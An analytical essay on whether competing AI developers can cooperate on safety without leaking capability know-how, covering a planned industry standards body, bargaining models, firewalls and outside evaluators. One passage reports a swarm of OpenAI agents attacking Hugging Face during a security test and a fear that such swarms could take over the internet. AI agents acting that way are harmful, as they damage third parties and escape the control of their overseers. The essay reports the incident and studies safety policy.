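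On 24 September, people familiar with the plan said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intended to launch their joint AI safety body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026)). Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration (Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

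*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead with AI safety organisation* (Li Jia, 2026, in Chinese) gives more detail from the same report. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. A US government centre already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up.

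That choice affects what rivals could learn. Writing an incident form requires little know-how from anyone, but if SAFA tested models, its staff would see the unreleased products of several competitors. The companies might prefer this to testing each other, because a neutral tester could tell each company only about its own model. The tester would have to be neutral, though, and one possible scientific adviser on the group's list, Paul Christiano, sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Li Jia. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list, and SAFA could set rules about what its advisers see.

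Membership was also undecided. Li Jia reports that Meta and many developers of openly released models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that these companies would have little say in rules that might later bind them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has an interest in saying so because he competes with them, but an alliance can benefit its members at outsiders' expense even if no member takes anything from another.

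The plan also went against Meserole's advice in June that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. All three companies already belonged to the Forum. If SAFA could hold companies to a standard, it would do something the Forum does not, but its enforcement powers were still undefined in late September.

At the end of that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each promised internal controls on its models and independent audits. President Trump called the promises "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026)). The promises do not require the companies to show each other anything.

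There was no clear public sign by early December 2026 that SAFA had opened, chosen its leaders or confirmed its members.

### Has a developer used safety work to catch up?

There seems to be no documented case of a developer learning anything relevant to capabilities from joint safety work with a rival, or of one leaving such work because a rival was learning too much. The closest case is Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, but that concerned OpenAI's ordinary use of the model, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

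The lack of cases is weak evidence that nothing has leaked, because outsiders cannot see most of what the companies exchange. The full text of the Forum's agreement is not public, as a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complains, so it is unclear whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The same participant suggests that private channels could make companies more willing to share sensitive research, because it would reach other developers but not the public. If so, the exchanges that carry the most know-how would be the hardest to study.

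The companies might not notice a leak either. Developers rarely publish how they trained their latest models, so a company has little published evidence of whether a rival used its method. Even if the company found that the rival had used it, the method could have come from outside the joint work.

A partner's improved model is weak evidence that it learned a useful technique from a joint project, because AI models improve quickly anyway. Suppose partners learn a useful technique in 10 of 100 joint projects, and 9 of those 10 partners release a much better model within six months. Of the 90 partners that learn nothing useful, 63 also release a much better model in that time. Only 9 of the 72 partners with better models learned something useful from the project, so a company that sees its partner improve should raise its estimate of the chance that this happened from 10% to 12.5%.

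A distinctive mistake would be better evidence of copying. Mapmakers have sometimes drawn nonexistent streets so that they could recognise copies of their maps. A developer could similarly include a harmless oddity in the test data it shares and check whether a rival's model later reproduces it. This might catch a partner that trained on the data, but not an engineer who remembered a good idea from a meeting and reworked it.

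Neither company has much reason to publicise a leak, because the one that gained would be admitting that it broke the spirit of the agreement, and the one that lost out would be telling its investors that a rival has its methods.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute outside safety work shows how hard it can be to trace an idea, even when the result is public. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can. About 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

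The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on the problem together but had not yet published. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about this work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

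Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI's staff could have heard that a certain approach was working without seeing the proof. Someone could pass on a hint like that in conversation, and it could save a rival months of searching. It would leave no trace in the finished proof, because a computer can check that each step follows from the last but not why someone chose that approach.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with a great deal of help from AI, that solutions can break down with no outside force. The proof shows that they had done serious work of their own on the subject, but it does not settle what OpenAI knew in September. Mathematicians can at least compare the two published proofs, whereas in a similar dispute over a training method, both versions would probably be secret.

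## Would AI developers share, withhold or leave?

Models of learning races can be used to infer what might happen if rival AI developers did more safety work together, though researchers do not seem to have tested these models on AI developers. A race is likely only if the private benefit is large, the common benefit isn't enough to keep the partners in the alliance, learning takes long enough for them to race, and partners lose little by leaving.

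### Would there be anything to race for?

Joint safety work has a very low relative scope by Khanna and colleagues' measure. A developer earns money by selling models, and a safety project sells nothing, so almost any commercial gain from it is private. The size of that gain depends on what the partners learn.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. The figure is promotional, but a method that won a rival a thousandth of that market would bring in $30 billion. The private benefit is therefore probably large for training methods, possibly large for interpretability, and small for most of what developers have shared so far.

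The kind of joint work also affects whether the common benefit keeps the partners together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways developers could cooperate directly. The table lists six of them and adds an inference about what a developer would lose in each case if its partner left.

| Joint work | What a developer loses if its partner leaves |
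|---|---|
| Reporting incidents to each other | Warnings about future incidents |
| Testing each other's models | Future tests, but not the faults already found |
| Exchanging safety methods | Little, once it can use the methods itself |
| Sharing computing power | The use of the partner's machines |
| Agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold | The assurance that its partner will pause too |
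| Setting open technical standards | Little, once the standards are public |

An exchange of methods is the kind of joint work most likely to end early, because it offers a large private benefit and developers have little reason to stay once they have learned the methods. Sharing incident reports offers little private benefit, and developers will want to keep receiving new reports.

The speed of learning may matter more for AI than it did for cars. In the illustration with firms A and B, A left because waiting six months for B would have cost 6 and brought in only 4. If the wait had been six days, it would have cost 0.2 and A would have stayed. AI developers can try many ideas within days, so neither partner would wait long for the other. The danger is at the start, because a rival may be using a method on Tuesday that a developer explained on Monday. The developer therefore has to decide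 how much to explain before it has received anything.

Know-how about large training runs is probably slower to learn, since engineers may have to work through several runs before they understand what goes wrong. This makes a learning race over it more plausible. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If so, developers may learn each other's methods more quickly, and those methods may become outdated sooner.

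AI developers seem more likely to withhold information than to leave. Leaving would be easy formally, because most of the existing arrangements are voluntary and the partners have built nothing together that they would have to abandon. But employees might object if their company publicly left a safety project. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. A company can avoid a dispute with such employees by staying and sending fewer or less informative reports.

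### A leader and a follower

The bargaining model of Arora and colleagues deals with this decision to withhold. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a leading developer and a follower consider working together on a training method that makes models more honest. Finishing the project would earn them a combined 100, and sharing what they know would cost them 10 each.

If the follower learned the leader's methods and then left, it could earn 90 by improving its own models. The leader would learn little in return and would face a stronger competitor, leaving it 10 worse off than if it had shared nothing. The leader's outside option is therefore −10. The model allows negative outside options, which arise when one partner uses the other's know-how to compete with it.

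Both developers share only if the net value of sharing is at least the gap between their outside options. The net value is 100 − 20 = 80, and the gap is 90 − (−10) = 100, so the leader withholds.

Now suppose the follower builds a firewall between the staff who work with the leader and its own product teams. If the project broke up, the follower would be slower to use what it had learned. Its outside option falls to 50, and the leader's rises to 0.

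| | Without a firewall | With a firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's outside option | 90 | 50 |
| Leader's outside option | −10 | 0 |
| Gap | 100 | 50 |
| Follower's payoff if both share | 90 | 65 |
| Leader's payoff if both share | −10 | 15 |
| Outcome | Leader withholds, and both earn 0 | Both share |

With the firewall, the leader earns its outside option of 0 plus half of the remaining 50, minus 10 for its share of the cost, for a total of 15. The follower gives up some bargaining power but earns 65 instead of nothing.

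The follower has the weaker models but the stronger bargaining position, because it would gain more from a break-up. The follower therefore has to restrain itself, whereas in the Cisco, Toyota and Intel cases the leading firm had to. A follower may find this hard to accept if it joined mainly to catch up.

The follower would also prefer a weak firewall. With outside options of 75 and −5, the gap is exactly 80, so the leader breaks even and the follower earns 80 instead of 65. Even with the stronger firewall, the follower could raise its payoff from 65 to 90 by removing the firewall after the leader had shared, so the leader needs to know that the follower would then lose more than 25 in other ways.

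The partners could also narrow the gap by trading knowledge. A developer that leads overall may still be behind in one area, as Anthropic was in 2025, when its models resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3. If the leader also learned something valuable, the outside options might be 50 and 30. The gap would then be 20, and the leader would earn 30, twice as much as with the firewall alone.

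### Taking an insight without leaving

The model includes only the gains that a firm makes by ending the alliance, but an AI developer can use its partner's method in its next AI system without leaving the alliance.

In the example with a firewall, the leader expects to earn 15. If the follower uses something it has learned to take business worth 20 from the leader while the project continues, the leader ends up 5 worse off. Let *x* be the follower's outside option, *y* the leader's, and *h* the harm that the leader expects during the project. The leader now shares only if

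*V* − *I* ≥ (*x* − *y*) + 2*h*.

The harm counts twice because the leader suffers all of it but receives only half of any increase in the project's value. With the firewall, the leader can tolerate harm of up to 15.

OpenAI's use of Claude before the launch of GPT-5 was separate from the joint tests, but it shows how a developer could take private benefits without leaving joint work. OpenAI could use Claude for its own purposes and still test it. If developers can do both, the one that is learning has no reason to leave the joint work, but its partner does.

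### Benefits for companies that never joined

Firms outside an alliance normally gain little from it, but if two AI developers prevent an accident through joint safety work, every developer gains.

Suppose a safety method would cost 20 to develop and, by reducing the risk of an accident, would be worth 6 to each of five developers, or 30 in total. If two of them develop it, each pays 10 and gains 6, while the other three gain 6 without paying. If all five split the cost equally, each pays 4, for a net gain of 2. But a developer that let the other four pay would have a net gain of 6. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and the method may never be developed.

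In this situation the developers would send too few people to the joint work, whereas firms in a learning race send too many because each is trying to finish first. The Frontier Model Forum's funding for research and evaluations is consistent with this, since about $10 million is a small sum for six companies of this size, though each company also pays for its own safety research.

A private benefit can help solve this problem. If the method also improved its makers' products by 5 each, two developers would each gain 11 for a cost of 10, so they would go ahead. The capability-relevant insight that makes partners wary of each other may therefore also make the work worthwhile. But the project would then speed up AI development as well as make it safer.

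### Does shared danger prevent racing?

Some people think the danger from AI is now so great that rivals' common interest outweighs anything they could take from each other. Amodei supports this view with an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, and he wants every leading company to act as if the incident had been its own. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

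*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, makes the milder argument that some safety advances give a developer hardly any competitive edge, so it loses little by sharing them. Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety in much the same way. This argument supports joint work on those subjects, and it would hold even if the danger were modest. Felstead adds that cooperation could reduce hostility, because each company would come to depend on the others' commitment to safety.

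On the other side, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Bessent was talking about countries pausing, but the same reasoning would rule out any joint work that let a rival catch up, whatever its benefits for safety. Bucknall and colleagues write, without endorsing this reasoning, that a state that leads, or believes it does, may refuse to cooperate if its rival would gain more.

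Karpf's commercial version of the argument is that technology companies racing for customers and investors will do what brings in money, and that the company calling loudest for restraint is the one that is winning. Karpf concludes that the industry should not regulate itself. It also seems to follow that a company close to overtaking its rivals, or to losing its lead, has the most to fear from a leak.

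In the leader-and-follower example, suppose that sharing would reduce the chance of a serious accident at the follower by one percentage point, and that such an accident would cost the leader 2,000. The lower risk is worth 20 to the leader whether or not the follower stays. Without a firewall, the leader stood to lose 10 by sharing. With the lower risk included, it would gain 10, so it would share.

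But if the two are nearly level, so that the leader's outside option after sharing is −50 instead of −10, the leader would lose 30 in the bargain, more than the 20 it would gain from greater safety. Shared danger can therefore give a leader reason to share, but only if its help would make the rival noticeably safer and the leader would be harmed by an accident at the rival. Neither condition is certain to hold. An accident at one company might send its customers to another, and Amodei's urging companies to treat OpenAI's incident as their own suggests that they don't already do so.

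A leader may even have a safety reason to withhold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company puts pressure on the rest. This works best for the leading company, so a company that believes in the strategy could think a leak would harm safety as well as its profits. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and points out that, by Amodei's own account, it can work from second place.

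The companies' proposals are more informative than their stated concern. Amodei proposes outside evaluators, common standards and limits on the speed of development, and says his plan would give companies more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". None of its three steps is to exchange unpublished training methods. So even though Amodei considers the danger urgent, he has mainly proposed work from which rivals would learn little.

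### Which safeguards would suit AI developers?

Once a method is published, the follower can't leave with something that its other competitors lack, so its outside option is worth less. Anthropic's strategy relies partly on other companies adopting its published safety techniques. But publication also helps competitors that contributed nothing, so a leader will probably publish only what it doesn't need to keep to itself. Some material is too dangerous to publish. A list of working jailbreaks, for example, would help criminals as much as developers.

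Developers can also rely on independent evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and they had begun work by November. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

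A rival learns almost nothing from an independent evaluation unless the same people evaluate both companies. Someone who has watched one developer train its models can't forget what they saw when advising another. Cisco faced this problem, known as "residuals", with its partners. Separate teams for each company would help, as would a waiting period before an evaluator could join a competitor. Independent evaluators can't replace joint research, because each developer still has to fix the faults the evaluators find.

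Developers that test each other's models can limit the access they give. A leader might allow a fixed number of questions, forbid its partner to train on the answers and hide the model's written reasoning. The limit on questions would have to be low, because researchers in Shanghai needed only about 5,000 of o1's answers to train another model. But a low limit makes the test less useful. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 2,000 conversations has only about an 18% chance of finding it.

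Separating teams is harder in AI than it was at Toyota, whose advisers could help a supplier without telling the purchasing division anything. A training method makes a model safer only if the people who train the model use it, and a firewall is supposed to exclude those people. In the example, the firewall works only if the project is still worth at least 70, because its value minus the sharing cost of 20 must at least equal the gap of 50. Threat reports lose little of their usefulness if a security team keeps them to itself, but a method for training honest models could lose nearly all its value if it never left the safety team.

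The leader would also need to know that the firewall was still in place. Embedded evaluators could perhaps check this, since they already verify a company's other commitments. Their checks would make the follower's promise much easier to believe, though the evaluators might still miss informal conversations.

Ties among researchers are a weaker safeguard. Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed the July statement, so people at rival companies clearly share a concern about safety. But relational capital develops over years of working together, and signing the same statement doesn't replace that. In Kale and colleagues' survey, relational capital was strongly related to learning but had no clear effect of its own on protection. Friendship between rival researchers would probably make joint work more productive, but it would also make leaks more likely.

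Researchers can also spread good practice by changing jobs. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to fit in. In any case, the other companies learn what job candidates value without learning anything about how to build a model.

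### Do the collaborations so far fit?

The record mostly fits the prediction that rivals will share where the private benefit is low and withhold where it is high. A rival would learn little about building models from the Frontier Model Forum's warnings, the tests of released models or the plan for a standards body.

Much of this is what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, in which the parties pursue a common goal separately, rather than collaboration, in which they work on it together. The joint paper on written reasoning, for example, recommended that each developer monitor its own models. Coordination exposes little know-how, so it needs few of these safeguards.

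There is no sign of the other pattern, in which partners race to learn and the winner leaves. No follower has publicly offered to build a firewall to persuade a leader to teach it a training method. In the bargaining model, a follower should make such an offer if it wants the method badly enough and the leader would believe the offer. Perhaps followers have easier ways to learn, such as hiring the leader's staff or distilling its models.

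Developers may also keep cooperation narrow for reasons other than fear of what a rival might learn. Felstead argues that antitrust law may deter them from working together even where their fears of breaking it are unfounded, and notes that Anthropic asked regulators for antitrust guidance in 2024. Politics also influenced the plan for a standards body. According to Li Jia, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

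A change in the law could help show which explanation is right. If antitrust law is the main obstacle, developers should start to exchange more valuable know-how once it is clearly legal. If they fear teaching a competitor, they will go on sharing much the same things. The exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed, which lawmakers had added to an annual defence bill by mid-September 2026, according to Claims Journal, would be a poor test. It mostly covers warnings that developers have little competitive reason to withhold, so they might share more of them under either explanation.
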